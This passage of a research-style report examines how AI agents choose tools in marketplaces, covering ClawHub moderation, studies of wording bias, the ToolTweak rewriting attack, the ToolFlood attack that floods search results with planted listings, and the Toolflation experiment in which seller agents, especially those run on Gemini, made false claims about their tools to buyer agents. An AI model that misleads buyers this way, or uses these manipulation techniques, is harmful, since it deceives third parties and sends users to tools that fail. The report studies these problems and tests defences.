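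People could review the flagged skills before ClawHub acts, but they would have to keep up with new versions. OpenClaw says it scans thousands of publications a day. If 2,000 arrive in a day and the broad scanner checks them all, it would flag about 400. Reviewing those for ten minutes each would take nearly 70 hours, or the full working day of eight or nine people, every day of the week.

### Who decides, and how publishers can appeal

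ClawHub avoids much of this work by warning about many skills and blocking few. In the data from 31 May, ClawScan rated 37.8% of skills suspicious and 0.3% malicious. A warning harms an honest publisher less than a block does, but users may start to ignore warnings that appear on more than a third of skills.

According to a copy of OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* from May, if static analysis flagged one skill as malicious, ClawHub automatically hid all of that publisher's skills until an administrator lifted the hold. This limits the damage from someone who uploads hundreds of bad skills, but it also puts honest publishers with large collections at greater risk from false positives. If each skill had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a publisher with 100 skills would have almost a 10% chance of having them all hidden.

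ClawHub has since automated more of these decisions. Under a process added to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* between its June and November versions, ClawHub checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and automatically warns those who reach a threshold for a possible ban. If a publisher is still over the threshold at the first eligible check after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without a human decision. The rules do not define the signs of abuse or the threshold.

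Publishers have some ways to contest a decision. In May, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* let owners request a new scan and said they might be able to appeal. The November rules give banned publishers an appeal form. Under the same rules, if a scanner has flagged a skill as malicious, its owner should download the results, fix the problem and submit a new version. This suits honest publishers who have made a mistake, but attackers can use the same results to learn what to disguise.

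If a harmless skill is held by mistake, its publisher may have nothing to fix. ClawHub can lift a hold once it confirms a false alarm, but its rules set no deadline for doing so. According to a copy of the OpenClaw repository, the instructions for ClawHub's moderators allow only administrators to lift bans and account holds. ClawHub's rules mention no outside reviewer, so a publisher who disputes a scan result has to convince the organisation that runs the scanner.

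## How a listing's wording steers an agent's choice

Fake downloads on ClawHub moved a skill up the search results. In controlled experiments, sellers achieved a similar effect by changing only a listing's wording, or by adding enough well-placed listings to push every rival out of the search. Most of these experiments used identical tools or tools that never ran, so they measure how choices shift, not what the user loses.

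### From request to tool call

When a user asks an agent to email a colleague, a large catalogue may have thousands of tools, too many for the agent to read through. A search step therefore narrows them to a handful first. Many systems do this with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the search computes an embedding for the request and returns the listings whose embeddings are closest to it.

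The language model then reads the name, description and input format of each result. The input format lists the fields a tool accepts, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. The model picks a tool and fills in the fields without seeing the tool's code, and the agent's software makes the call. Skills work similarly. According to *SkillSeek* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's skills starts with an entry of about 30 tokens (short pieces of text) for each skill and loads the full instructions only if the skill seems relevant.

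Fake downloads and floods of listings affect which tools the search returns, while praise in a description mainly affects which of those tools the model picks.

### Preferences without a manipulator

Models pick some tools more often than equivalent ones even when nobody is trying to influence them. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (*BiasBusters*, 2025) gave seven models ten tasks, such as weather forecasting, each with five suitable tools and 100 requests. They ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each tool came first once.

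If *Pᵢ* is the share of picks that tool *i* receives and there are *K* tools, their measure of bias is

½ × Σ |*Pᵢ* − 1/*K*|.

With five tools, an even split gives each 20%. If one tool gets 60% and the others 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the picks would have to move to make the shares equal. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 for their preferences among tools. For list positions, scores ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If all of DeepSeek's excess picks went to the first position, it would choose the tool listed there about 70% of the time.

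Shuffling the list spreads the advantage of being listed first across the tools, but it doesn't remove agents' preferences for particular tools. Blankenstein and colleagues measured seven features that together explained less than 40% of the variation in these preferences. The best predictor was how closely a tool's description matched the request. Training accounts for some of the remaining variation. When the researchers trained a small model further on text about one tool, that tool's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. *AgentProv* (2026) also attributes such preferences to training, and uses them to tell families of models apart.

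### One added sentence

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of wording by offering models two copies of the same tool, one with an edited description. Each copy came first in half of the 516 tests. The table gives the share of tests in which the model used each copy correctly. The shares can add up to more than 100% because a model could call both copies in the same test.

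| Text added to one copy | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Should be called whenever possible | 71.5% / 23.6% | 49.8% / 25.4% |
| Most effective function for this purpose | 79.5% / 18.0% | 58.1% / 18.2% |
| Both of these claims | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Actively maintained | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Developed by Google | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
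| Several edits combined | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

The study's headline figure of more than ten times the usage compares a copy given the combined edit with its rival. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy in 80.2% of tests and the second in 13.6%, an average of about 47%. Compared with that average, the combined edit multiplied a copy's use by about 1.6, while its rival lost most of its use.

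The sentence that made both claims worked on all ten models, but its strength varied. OpenAI's o4-mini used listings with this sentence about 17 times as often as rivals with a range of other edits, while ToolACE-2-8B used them about twice as often. Since o4-mini is a reasoning model, thinking more before choosing does not necessarily protect an agent.

Some wording effects are useful, because an accurate description gives the model better evidence than a vague one. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), which examined 10,831 MCP servers, found that servers with accurate and complete descriptions were up to 3.6 times as likely to be chosen over equivalent ones. A defence that removed every effect of wording would also remove this incentive to write good documentation.

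### Rewriting by trial and feedback

A seller can also automate the search for persuasive wording. In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites a tool's name and description for up to ten rounds, based on how often an agent picks the tool. The tool competes with four others that do the same job, so an even split would give it 20% of the picks. The researchers shuffled the order of the tools and used 100 requests for each of ten tasks.

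They compared this method with a fixed advertising text based on Faghih and colleagues' edits. They also tested a defence in which the agent's own model first paraphrases every description in neutral language.

| Share of picks | No manipulation | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, paraphrased | Fixed text | Fixed text, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% | 69% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% | 56% | 21% |
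| GPT-OSS-20B | 19% | 74% | 63% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 89% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 27% | 38% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 34% | 61% | 33% |

The fixed text did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, even though ToolTweak's figures are the best of several rounds and so may be a few points too high. A seller therefore needs no special method to gain an advantage. ToolTweak's wording does survive paraphrasing better, perhaps because it works the bias into what look like factual claims. Tuning ToolTweak against the paraphrasing recovered part of its lost share on every model, bringing it to 60% on DeepSeek.

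The paraphrasing also left tool names unchanged. Sneh and colleagues found that names strongly influenced which tools agents chose, and that agents could choose two identical tools at very different rates when one name ended in "1" and the other in "2". Replacing names with neutral labels would remove this influence, but the researchers did not test this.

When a listing tuned for one model was shown to another, its success depended mostly on the model doing the choosing. DeepSeek picked such listings about 60% of the time on average, whichever model had written them. Gemini and Llama usually picked them between 20% of the time, which is no better than chance, and 40%. Sellers who saw both users' requests and rival listings reached around 80%, while those who saw neither still reached around 60%.

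A second defence used a language model to flag text that was hard to predict. It failed because ToolTweak's descriptions were, if anything, slightly more predictable than the originals. ToolTweak's descriptions were also much longer, so a filter that considered both predictability and length might work better, though an attacker could adapt to that too.

### Tests on newer models

Some of the effects found in these 2025 studies persist in newer models. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) repeated two of Faghih and colleagues' edits on GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The models' choices were split roughly evenly before the edits, and the sentence with both claims raised the edited tool's share by 49 percentage points on nano and 38 on mini.

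Wang also tested praise that contained no information, such as calling a weather tool "world-class", and padded the other descriptions to the same length. Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share from 53% to 96% on nano and from 47% to 90% on mini. The gains were smaller (35 and 31 points) for tool types that Wang had set aside until the analysis was final. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a forecast, helped about as much as one superlative.

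In an exploratory test with five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the one with sales copy every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 47% of trials.

The input format may matter even more than the description. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models in August and September 2026, changing one part of a listing at a time. Changes to the input format had the largest and most consistent effects. In a comparison of two email tools, renaming the field "to" as "recipient_id" cut a tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, probably because the new name suggests an account number instead of an email address. Renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. An honest developer could unknowingly lose most of an agent's traffic by choosing the wrong field name.

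List position also affects the choice, but not in a consistent direction. In Wang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two identical tools only 21% of the time. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the same model always picked the first of two tools that differed only in name or description. A registry cannot correct for a bias that reverses between set-ups, so it is safer to randomise the order.

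These results may not hold for the most capable agents. Wang's main experiments used two small models, and Li and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where they could.

### When praise leads to the wrong tool

If two tools are identical, a biased choice hurts rival sellers but not the user. To see when it might hurt the user too, Wang added the praise to the listing of a tool that could not do the job.

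Praise in a listing never led either GPT model to pick a tool that lacked the required region or language, but it did lead them to pick tools whose numerical limits were too low. Nano picked such a tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it, while mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, the task involved a 300 MB file, and nano picked a tool with a 5 MB limit in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. Nobody ran the tools, but that upload would presumably have failed. Wang separated numerical limits from region and language limits only after seeing the data, and the numerical result for mini is based on only two types of tool.

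A clear requirement can also outweigh the usual biases. When a request asked to copy in another person, all five models in the study by Li and colleagues picked the only email tool with a field for it, even when that tool was listed second.

Wang's most promising remedy was to show limits in separate fields and remove the sales text, which raised nano's correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. Most of the gain came from removing the praise, since nano chose correctly in 84% of trials when the limits appeared in ordinary sentences without praise. A "Sponsored" label cut the advertised tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points on four of five models, while a general warning to the agent affected only Claude. Separate fields help only if their contents are true, and Wang did not test how a registry would check them.

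*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared five marketplace skills for each of 23 tasks on three combinations of model and agent software. In 27 of the 69 comparisons (39%), the agent's success rate depended on which skill it used. Ranking skills by the operations they support, instead of by general relevance, raised the top choice's success rate by about four to six points. The study did not test manipulation, but its results suggest that a badly chosen skill often makes no measurable difference and sometimes makes the task fail.

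### Crowding valid tools out of the search

All of these experiments assume that the valid tools reach the model. In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) added listings that took every place in the search results, so the model had no good tool to choose, however well it read the descriptions.

In the embedding space used for search, requests for the same kind of task form a cluster, and a listing near the middle is close to many of them. If the search returns five tools, an attacker who wants to fill the results needs five planted listings that are all closer to the request than the nearest valid tool. The same listings can do this for many requests, including ones the attacker has never seen.

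Jawad and Brunel tested ten tasks in a catalogue of 11,759 tools. For each task they added an average of 145 listings, or about 1.2% of the catalogue. These filled all five places for 91% of new requests, and the agents called a planted tool 95% to 96% of the time. Even 30 listings were enough for more than 80% in most tests, but 200 untargeted listings fooled the agents at most 1% of the time. Targeting matters far more than volume, so a small set of listings can hide one category of tools while the rest of the registry looks normal.

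Jawad and Brunel then added 100 listings and tried six defences with GPT-4o.

| Defence | No valid tool in the results | Agent called a planted tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Filter for hidden instructions | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Keyword matching as well as meaning | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Preference for varied results | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Preference for reputable tools | 56.2% | 68.8% |
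| At most two results per publisher | 0.0% | 41.4% |

Removing near-duplicates does little here because the planted listings differ from one another. The test of reputation gave every valid tool a perfect score and every planted tool a low one. An attacker could easily buy a better score where ratings are as cheap as they are on ERC-8004.

Limiting each publisher to two results worked best. The agent still called a planted tool 41.4% of the time, about what a random choice would give if two of the five results were planted. But all the planted listings came from one account, and three accounts would be enough to fill all five places.

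Jawad and Brunel name the official MCP Registry, Smithery and Glama among the open catalogues that suit such an attack, because publishing there takes little more than a free account or a cheap domain. They did not test the attack on any of them. A live directory may also rank by popularity or other signals, which could make the attack harder or give the attacker another signal to fake.

### Choosing at random

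Blankenstein and colleagues propose a simple way to treat equivalent tools fairly. A small model first removes the tools that cannot do the job, and the agent then picks one of the rest at random. In their test, 99.6% of the tools the small model kept were suitable, and it kept 89% of the suitable ones. The random pick stops praise and list position from favouring one suitable tool over another, but it also means that a slow or unreliable service gets as many calls as a good one.

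Random choice also favors sellers who flood the registry, as in the earlier example of copied listings. The agent could counter this by first picking a publisher at random and then one of that publisher's tools, but a seller with many accounts would still be chosen more often.

Faghih and colleagues suggest giving agents a record of how each tool has performed for others, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. Such a record would be much harder to manipulate through wording than a description, but it would need protection from the fake reviews and shared ownership that undermine the ratings on ERC-8004.

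## Toolflation: seller agents that overstate what their tools do

In the experiments on wording, researchers wrote the misleading descriptions themselves. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, left the writing to seller agents and told them only to get their tools selected more often. The sellers claimed more over time under all five models used to run them, and under one model the claims grew until buyers chose almost at random. The researchers call this growth "toolflation", after monetary inflation, because each claim is worth less as more circulate.

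### Twenty tools with known abilities

Tang and colleagues took the tools from the store of Apify, a company that hosts scrapers (programs that collect data from websites). They searched the store for "amazon" and "instagram" and chose the ten most used suitable tools for each, with at most one per vendor. They ignored what the descriptions said, so some tools only looked relevant. The Amazon set had two scrapers for product pages, three for search results, two for bestseller lists and two for reviews, plus a database of sellers' contact details.

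For each platform, the researchers chose 30 products or accounts, from famous to obscure, and 12 fields, such as a product's price or an account's follower count. Pairing each product or account with each field gave 360 questions per platform. The researchers ran every tool on every product or account and used fixed rules to check which fields it returned. So they knew before the market opened which tools could answer which questions, and could measure the buyer's loss from a bad choice.

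On Amazon, the two product scrapers could answer 92% and 83% of the questions, while four tools could answer none. A buyer who picked at random would succeed 28% of the time, and one who always knew the right tool would succeed 98% of the time. On Instagram, these figures were 35% and 94%. The study calls a tool weak if it could answer fewer than 10% of the questions, and each platform had four weak tools.

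### What sellers and buyers saw

Each tool had its own seller agent. In every round, the seller received the vendor's original description, the tool's input format and one real output from the tool. It also received all ten current descriptions and data on how often buyers had picked each tool in the previous round. It could keep its description or write a new one of up to 300 characters. It had no memory of earlier rounds and never received the buyers' questions. Its instructions did not mention honesty or exaggeration.

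The buyers were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer saw the ten descriptions in a new random order, with code names in place of the tools' real names, and picked one. It saw no vendor names, usage counts or prices, and was told that every tool cost the same. The session ended with the first call. The researchers then looked up whether that tool could have answered the question.

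The buyers went through all 360 questions once with the vendors' own descriptions and again after each of 19 rounds of rewriting. The sellers ran on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each of the 20 markets combined one of two platforms, one of two buyers and one of these five models, which all ten sellers in the market used.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

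The study has three measures of the descriptions, each averaged over the ten tools, and one of the buyers' results:

- *claimed fields*, the number of the 12 fields that a description names
- *unsupported claims*, the claimed fields that are missing from the sample output the seller saw, which measure honesty
- *overclaimed fields*, the claimed fields that the tool returned for fewer than half of the 30 products or accounts, which measure accuracy
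- *success*, the share of questions that the chosen tool could answer.

Suppose a seller's description of its tool lists a product's price, rating, bestseller rank and specification table, and its sample output has a price, a rating and a brand. When tested on 30 products, the tool returns a price for all of them, a rating for 12, a bestseller rank for 20 and a specification table for none.

This description claims that the tool returns four fields. The claims about the bestseller rank and the specification table are unsupported because neither field is in the sample. The specification table is also overclaimed, as is the rating, because the tool usually fails to return them. The rating is an honest mistake, since the seller could not know that its sample was unusual. The claim about the bestseller rank is mostly true, although the seller had no evidence for it.

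Gemini 3.8 Flash judged which fields each description named. Because it was also one of the sellers, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge a sample too. The two models agreed on 97% of decisions for Amazon and 99% for Instagram.

### Claims grew in every market

The average number of claimed fields rose in all 20 markets, and the descriptions became less accurate under every seller model. On Amazon, the vendors' descriptions averaged 0.4 overclaimed fields. In the last five rounds, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models and 5.6 under Gemini. On Instagram, it rose from 0.2 to between 0.4 and 1.0 under the same four models and to 4.4 under Gemini.

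The models differed even more in how many unsupported claims they made. In the final round, Gemini's descriptions averaged 4.7 such claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while no other model's averaged more than 0.8 on either. The vendors' own descriptions averaged 0.5 on Amazon and had none on Instagram.

A flaw in the measure affects the low figures more than the high ones. Two of the twenty tools never produced a usable sample, so their sellers saw an empty record or an error message, and every field they named counted as unsupported. If both sellers were on the same platform and claimed all 12 fields, they would add 24 claims, or 2.4 per description. Gemini's figures are higher than that. Under the other models, 0.8 per description is only eight claims in a market, and those two sellers could have made most of them.

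The table compares the vendors' descriptions with what happened in the last five rounds. The best tool is the one that could answer the most questions, and its share is an average over the two buyers. Where success is given as a range, the two ends are the two buyers' results.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Buyers' success, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram | Buyers' success, Instagram |
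|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 63% | 87–89% | 80% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% | 75% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% | 65% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% | 43% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% | 16% | 40% |

In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, the best tool lost at least ten percentage points of share. These shares are averages across buyers, and in some combinations the buyers differed widely. With GPT-5.6 Sol sellers on Amazon, for example, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

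Codex still succeeded on 83% of the questions in that market, because it had switched to other capable tools. A buyer that used the second-best product scraper for everything would have done equally well. Under the four milder models, the vendor of the best tool often lost business, while buyers lost little or nothing. In each of those markets, buyers chose weak tools at most 18 times out of 7,200.

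Under Gemini, weak tools were chosen 867 to 1,926 times per market, and buyers' success rates fell sharply on both platforms. The descriptions had become so similar that buyers picked the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of the questions, compared with 8% to 25% elsewhere. Because the order was random, a buyer that always picked the first tool would choose each of the ten tools about equally often, so its success rate would be the average of theirs, which is 28% on Amazon.

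### How a contact database became a product scraper

The database of seller contacts could not answer any of the 360 Amazon questions. Its vendor accurately described it as a list of Amazon sellers with their emails and phone numbers, and no buyer chose it.

In one market, with Claude Code as the buyer, the Gemini seller at first described its contact database truthfully and added words about seller research. By round four it was calling the database a "product & seller scraper" that returned prices and stock, and it won 10 of the 360 choices. By round six it had copied the product scrapers' opening sentence and list of fields, and it won 17. In rounds eight and fourteen it went back to describing a contact database, and both times its sales stopped until it copied the product scrapers again. In its best round it won 53 choices (15%), more than a random buyer would have given it.

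Under the other four models, the seller of the same database was describing seller contacts by the end of the run and was never chosen in the final round. It had the same sample output, instructions and reason to exaggerate.

### From cheap talk to a market for lemons

Every seller in this market wants buyers to choose its tool, whatever the tool can do. Game theorists call such motives transparent, a term that *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) takes from the economists Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid. If a claim takes no effort to make, goes unchecked and attracts buyers, then sellers of good and bad tools both have a reason to make it.

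The claim then stops carrying information. Let *g* be the share of tools that can return a field, *a* the chance that the description of such a tool names the field, and *b* the chance that the description of any other tool names it. Among the tools that name the field, the share that can return it is

*ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

Suppose two of ten tools can return a bestseller rank, and both of their descriptions list this feature. If one of the other eight descriptions also lists it, two of the three claims are true. If all eight do, only two of the ten claims are true, and the descriptions no longer help the buyer find a tool with that feature.

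No seller gains by being the only one to stop promoting its tool. Wang describes the choice between plain and promotional text as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller does better by promoting its tool, but both end up worse off when both do it. In Wang's experiments, praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by *κ*, which was about 23 for GPT-5.4-nano. When two sellers both use plain text, each gets half the choices. If one adds praise, its share rises to *κ* / (*κ* + 1), or 96%. If the other then adds praise too, its share rises from 4% back to half, and both have paid for text that leaves their shares unchanged. Adding praise is still the better move for each seller unless it costs more than 92% of the income from its original half.

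False claims about fields also harm the buyer, who gets no answer. Tang and colleagues compare the result to Akerlof's market for lemons, where buyers cannot recognise quality and good products earn no reward for it. The comparison fits the Gemini markets, where the best tool ended with 11% and 16% of the choices, not far above the 10% that an equal split would give. But the experiment held prices equal and kept all ten sellers in every round, so it did not test Akerlof's next step, in which sellers of good products leave the market.

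Cheap talk can also be informative, even from someone who only wants a sale. In an example from *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024), a salesperson has two products, only one of which is good. If both pay the same commission, the salesperson loses nothing by recommending the good one. But this kind of honesty may be fragile. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that, in a related model, no informative communication survives when the listener is unsure what the speaker stands to gain.

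Each seller in the tool market had only one product, and those with weak products had no honest way to win. None of the questions asked for a seller's email address, so the seller of the contact database lost nothing by describing it as something else. In a real store, some buyers want seller contacts, and a vendor that misdescribes its contact database would lose those sales. The experiment may therefore overstate how much a seller gains from this kind of false description.

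Incentives also do not explain why the sellers running on four of the five models held back, since they had as much to gain from false claims as the sellers running on Gemini.

### Why more claims sometimes helped

With the four milder models, buyers succeeded more often at the end than at the start in eleven of sixteen markets. The clearest gains were on Instagram, where Claude Code succeeded on 74% of the questions with the vendors' descriptions and 93% with Grok's.

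Many of the vendors' descriptions were vague. Three in ten of those for Instagram tools promised complete data without saying what it included. That doesn't help a buyer choose between a profile scraper and a post scraper when it needs the caption of an account's latest post. The seller agents tended to replace these promises with lists of specific fields, most of them real, and buyers then made fewer wrong choices among the capable tools. A longer list with one false field can be more useful than a short, accurate description that omits what the buyer needs to know.

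Gemini's sellers named many more fields, but their lists were nearly the same for every tool. On Instagram, the share of descriptions with vague promises also rose under Gemini, from 30% to 48%. The study's count of unsupported claims excludes such promises, so it may understate the exaggeration there.

### One sentence asking for accuracy

Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with Claude Code as the buyer, changing only the sellers' instructions. One version added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tool returns and not to claim other fields. Another replaced the original objective with a statement that the seller's revenue depended entirely on being selected. The table gives averages for rounds five to nine with Gemini sellers.

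| Instructions to the sellers | Unsupported claims per description | Choices of the first-listed tool | Buyers' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get selected more often | 3.9 | 50% | 41% |
| The same, plus the request for accuracy | 0.8 | 11% | 94% |
| Revenue depends on being selected | 5.4 | 68% | 30% |

The request almost eliminated the harm. Gemini's sellers could evidently write honest descriptions but didn't by default. GPT-5.6 Sol's sellers behaved much the same under all three instructions, and buyers succeeded on 92% or 93% of the questions.

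An earlier experiment found that such requests often fail. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had four older models write listings for products from real brand catalogues. The instructions asked for honesty but also pressed the models to beat their rivals. Between 63% and 80% of the attributes the models added were false, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. The paper then tested six ways of asking for honesty. The most effective was a warning that false claims would damage the seller's reputation, but even then 43% of the attributes added by the best model were false.

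The two results are compatible. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and told them to win or to match their rivals. Tang and colleagues used newer models and added their request to a neutral objective. They did not test the request together with the statement about revenue, so their experiment does not show whether it would still work under that pressure. A vendor also has little reason to add the request if rivals leave it out.

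### Should safety tests include honesty to third parties?

Tang and colleagues conclude that before anyone uses a model as a seller, developers should test how honest it is towards people it never deals with. Most honesty tests examine what a model tells the person it is talking to. A Gemini seller could pass those tests because it told its vendor the truth and misled only the buyers.

The tenfold difference between models is the best argument for such a test. Depending on the seller model, buyers succeeded on about 90% or about 30% of the Amazon questions, and neither the vendors nor the buyers could have predicted this from the instructions. The test could also be quick, because in every market that collapsed, unsupported claims rose above the highest level seen under the other models within three rewrites, and no later than the round in which buyers' success first fell. In one Instagram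 market, success did not fall substantially until round eleven, well after this warning.

The test would also be cheap, because a developer could leave out the buyers, which accounted for about $6,000 of the study's $6,297 in model costs. The 1,320 turns by Gemini sellers cost $15. The developer could give a model a product's real output and some invented sales figures, then count the claims that the output does not support.

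The test should include several levels of sales pressure, because a pass under neutral instructions would be weak evidence of how a model behaves when its vendor demands more sales. It should also give sellers several sample outputs. A field missing from one output may not apply to that product, so a seller that names it could be guessing instead of lying.

The size of the harm outside the laboratory is less certain. Real buyers on Apify can see user numbers, ratings and the share of runs that succeed. Those figures would give an established tool some protection against a copied description, although a seller can easily fake such numbers, as with ClawHub's download counts. A real agent can also try a second tool when the first returns nothing, or remember the failure next time. The buyers in the experiment could do neither. Tang and colleagues removed these cues so that only the text could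 change the buyers' choices. Their result therefore isolates the effect of descriptions, but it is a poor guide to how large that effect will be on a particular site.

Real stores will also have sellers that run on different models. Suppose that, on Amazon, only the contact database copies the product scrapers, and that buyers divide their questions equally among the three matching descriptions. The success rate would then be the average of 92%, 83% and 0%, or about 58%. One dishonest seller could do much of the damage that ten would, because buyers believe its claim when the other sellers are honest. Honest sellers might also start to copy a dishonest one that was winning. The experiment tested neither situation, but both suggest that testing each model separately is not enough, since a vendor can choose whichever model sells best.

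### Publishing what each tool returns

Tang and colleagues propose that platforms show, next to each tool's description, their own records of the fields it returns. If buyers could see that the contact database had not returned a price in any of its last 1,000 runs, they would not believe its claim to be a product scraper. Economic theory suggests that sellers of good tools would then want to publish their results, and buyers could infer that sellers who did not publish had worse tools.

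Apify does not yet check this. It says its daily tests check whether a tool completes a run with its default input within five minutes. It marks tools that keep failing as under maintenance and later withdraws them. The contact database could pass this test every day, since it does work as a contact database. A successful run may not even contain the right data. In meditative_quota's *I am being charged for failed runs*, a customer of an Instagram scraper complained of getting error messages marked as "success", on a page that displayed a success rate above 99%.

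Records from customers' runs would also have weaknesses. A tool that customers use on obscure products will return fewer fields than an equally good one they use on bestsellers. A vendor could cheaply improve its record by running its own tool on easy cases, since the 600 runs in the study cost only $8.94, about 1.5 cents each. The platform would also have to inspect its customers' results, which can include private emails and phone numbers.

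A fixed test like the one in the study avoids most of these problems, because every tool is tested on the same products. At the study's prices, one test of ten tools would cost about $4.50, but most of the expense would be labour, since the researchers wrote the input for each run by hand and had to define what counted as a valid answer for every field. A registry that only stores listings, such as the official MCP Registry, has no runs to examine and would have to test servers itself or rely on someone who does.

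For qualities that a platform cannot test, Yang and colleagues propose a penalty based on complaints. If *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1 and *D* is the share of its buyers who complain, the seller loses reputation in proportion to

(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

Here *τ* is the complaint rate that the platform does not penalize, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. In the simulation it was about 7.5%, so a seller with a rate of 7% was not penalized. *λ* was about 3.6, which made the penalty 4.6 times as harsh for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The harsher penalty compensates for buyers examining trusted sellers less closely and so complaining less often. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this formula, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty.

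The penalty moved sales away from dishonest sellers but barely changed what they wrote. False claims fell substantially only when, after each loss of reputation, the software also added a note to the seller agent's instructions telling it to reconsider what it had done. A vendor that runs its own seller agent could leave the note out. Rivals could also invent complaints, as reviewers on ERC-8004 can invent ratings. Yang and colleagues did not test colluding sellers.

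### The power of the record keeper

A platform that publishes performance records decides which fields to test, on which products, and how many failures are too many. A vendor whose tool returns unusual data could get a poor record because nobody thought to test its best fields.

Apify already has similar power through the 0-to-100 score it calculates for every public tool. Cicvarek (2025), in *Actor Quality is here*, announced that search results would favour tools with higher scores. Apify's *Actor quality score* states that the score also correlates strongly with rankings in the search tool that outside AI agents use. It lists eight categories, including reliability, popularity and the developer's past success, but not their weights. An unchanged tool's score can still change when its rivals improve or Apify changes the formula.

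Apify has its own interests in which tools rank well. Its pricing guidance encourages vendors to offer discounts to customers on its paid subscription plans. It also sells tools that compete with those of independent developers in the same store. Nothing here shows that Apify ranks its own tools unfairly, but outsiders would find that hard to check. In a forum post titled *Store Ranking Algorithm*, a developer complained of ranking around 200th for "YouTube Scraper", below tools with poor ratings and some unrelated to YouTube, and asked how the ranking worked.

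A table of returned fields is easier to check than a combined score. Tang and colleagues published their test results and code, so a vendor that disputes a result can see which product and field it concerns and rerun the tool. A platform could do the same and let vendors challenge individual results. But if it published every test in advance, vendors could tune their tools to those 30 products, so it would have to keep some tests secret until it had run them.

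## Magentic Marketplace: agents that mislead other agents during a sale

The buyers of scraping tools read ten descriptions and picked one without contacting a seller. In *Magentic Marketplace* (October 2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues simulated a market where buyers and sellers talk before payment. Most of the team was at Microsoft.

An assistant agent acts for each customer, and a service agent acts for each business. A purchase has four steps:

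1. The assistant searches and gets a list of businesses with their descriptions.
2. It sends messages to some of them, for example to ask about prices or parking.
3. A service agent replies and can send a proposal that lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The assistant pays for one of the proposals.

The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants and home-improvement contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The main runs had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

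A customer's benefit from a purchase, or utility, is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*.

*V* is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and *P* is the price paid. Suppose a customer wants tacos and a drink at a restaurant with outdoor seating, and the items usually cost $15 together, so *V* is $30. If the customer pays $13 at a restaurant that meets every requirement, the utility is $17. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the utility is −$13, which is worse than buying nothing.

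Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases. The best possible total in the restaurant market was about $2,200, and GPT-4.1 came close to that total when the search returned the three best matches.

### More choice, worse purchases

With an ordinary keyword search, welfare fell as the search returned more businesses. The table gives approximate figures for the restaurant market from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the study.

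| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
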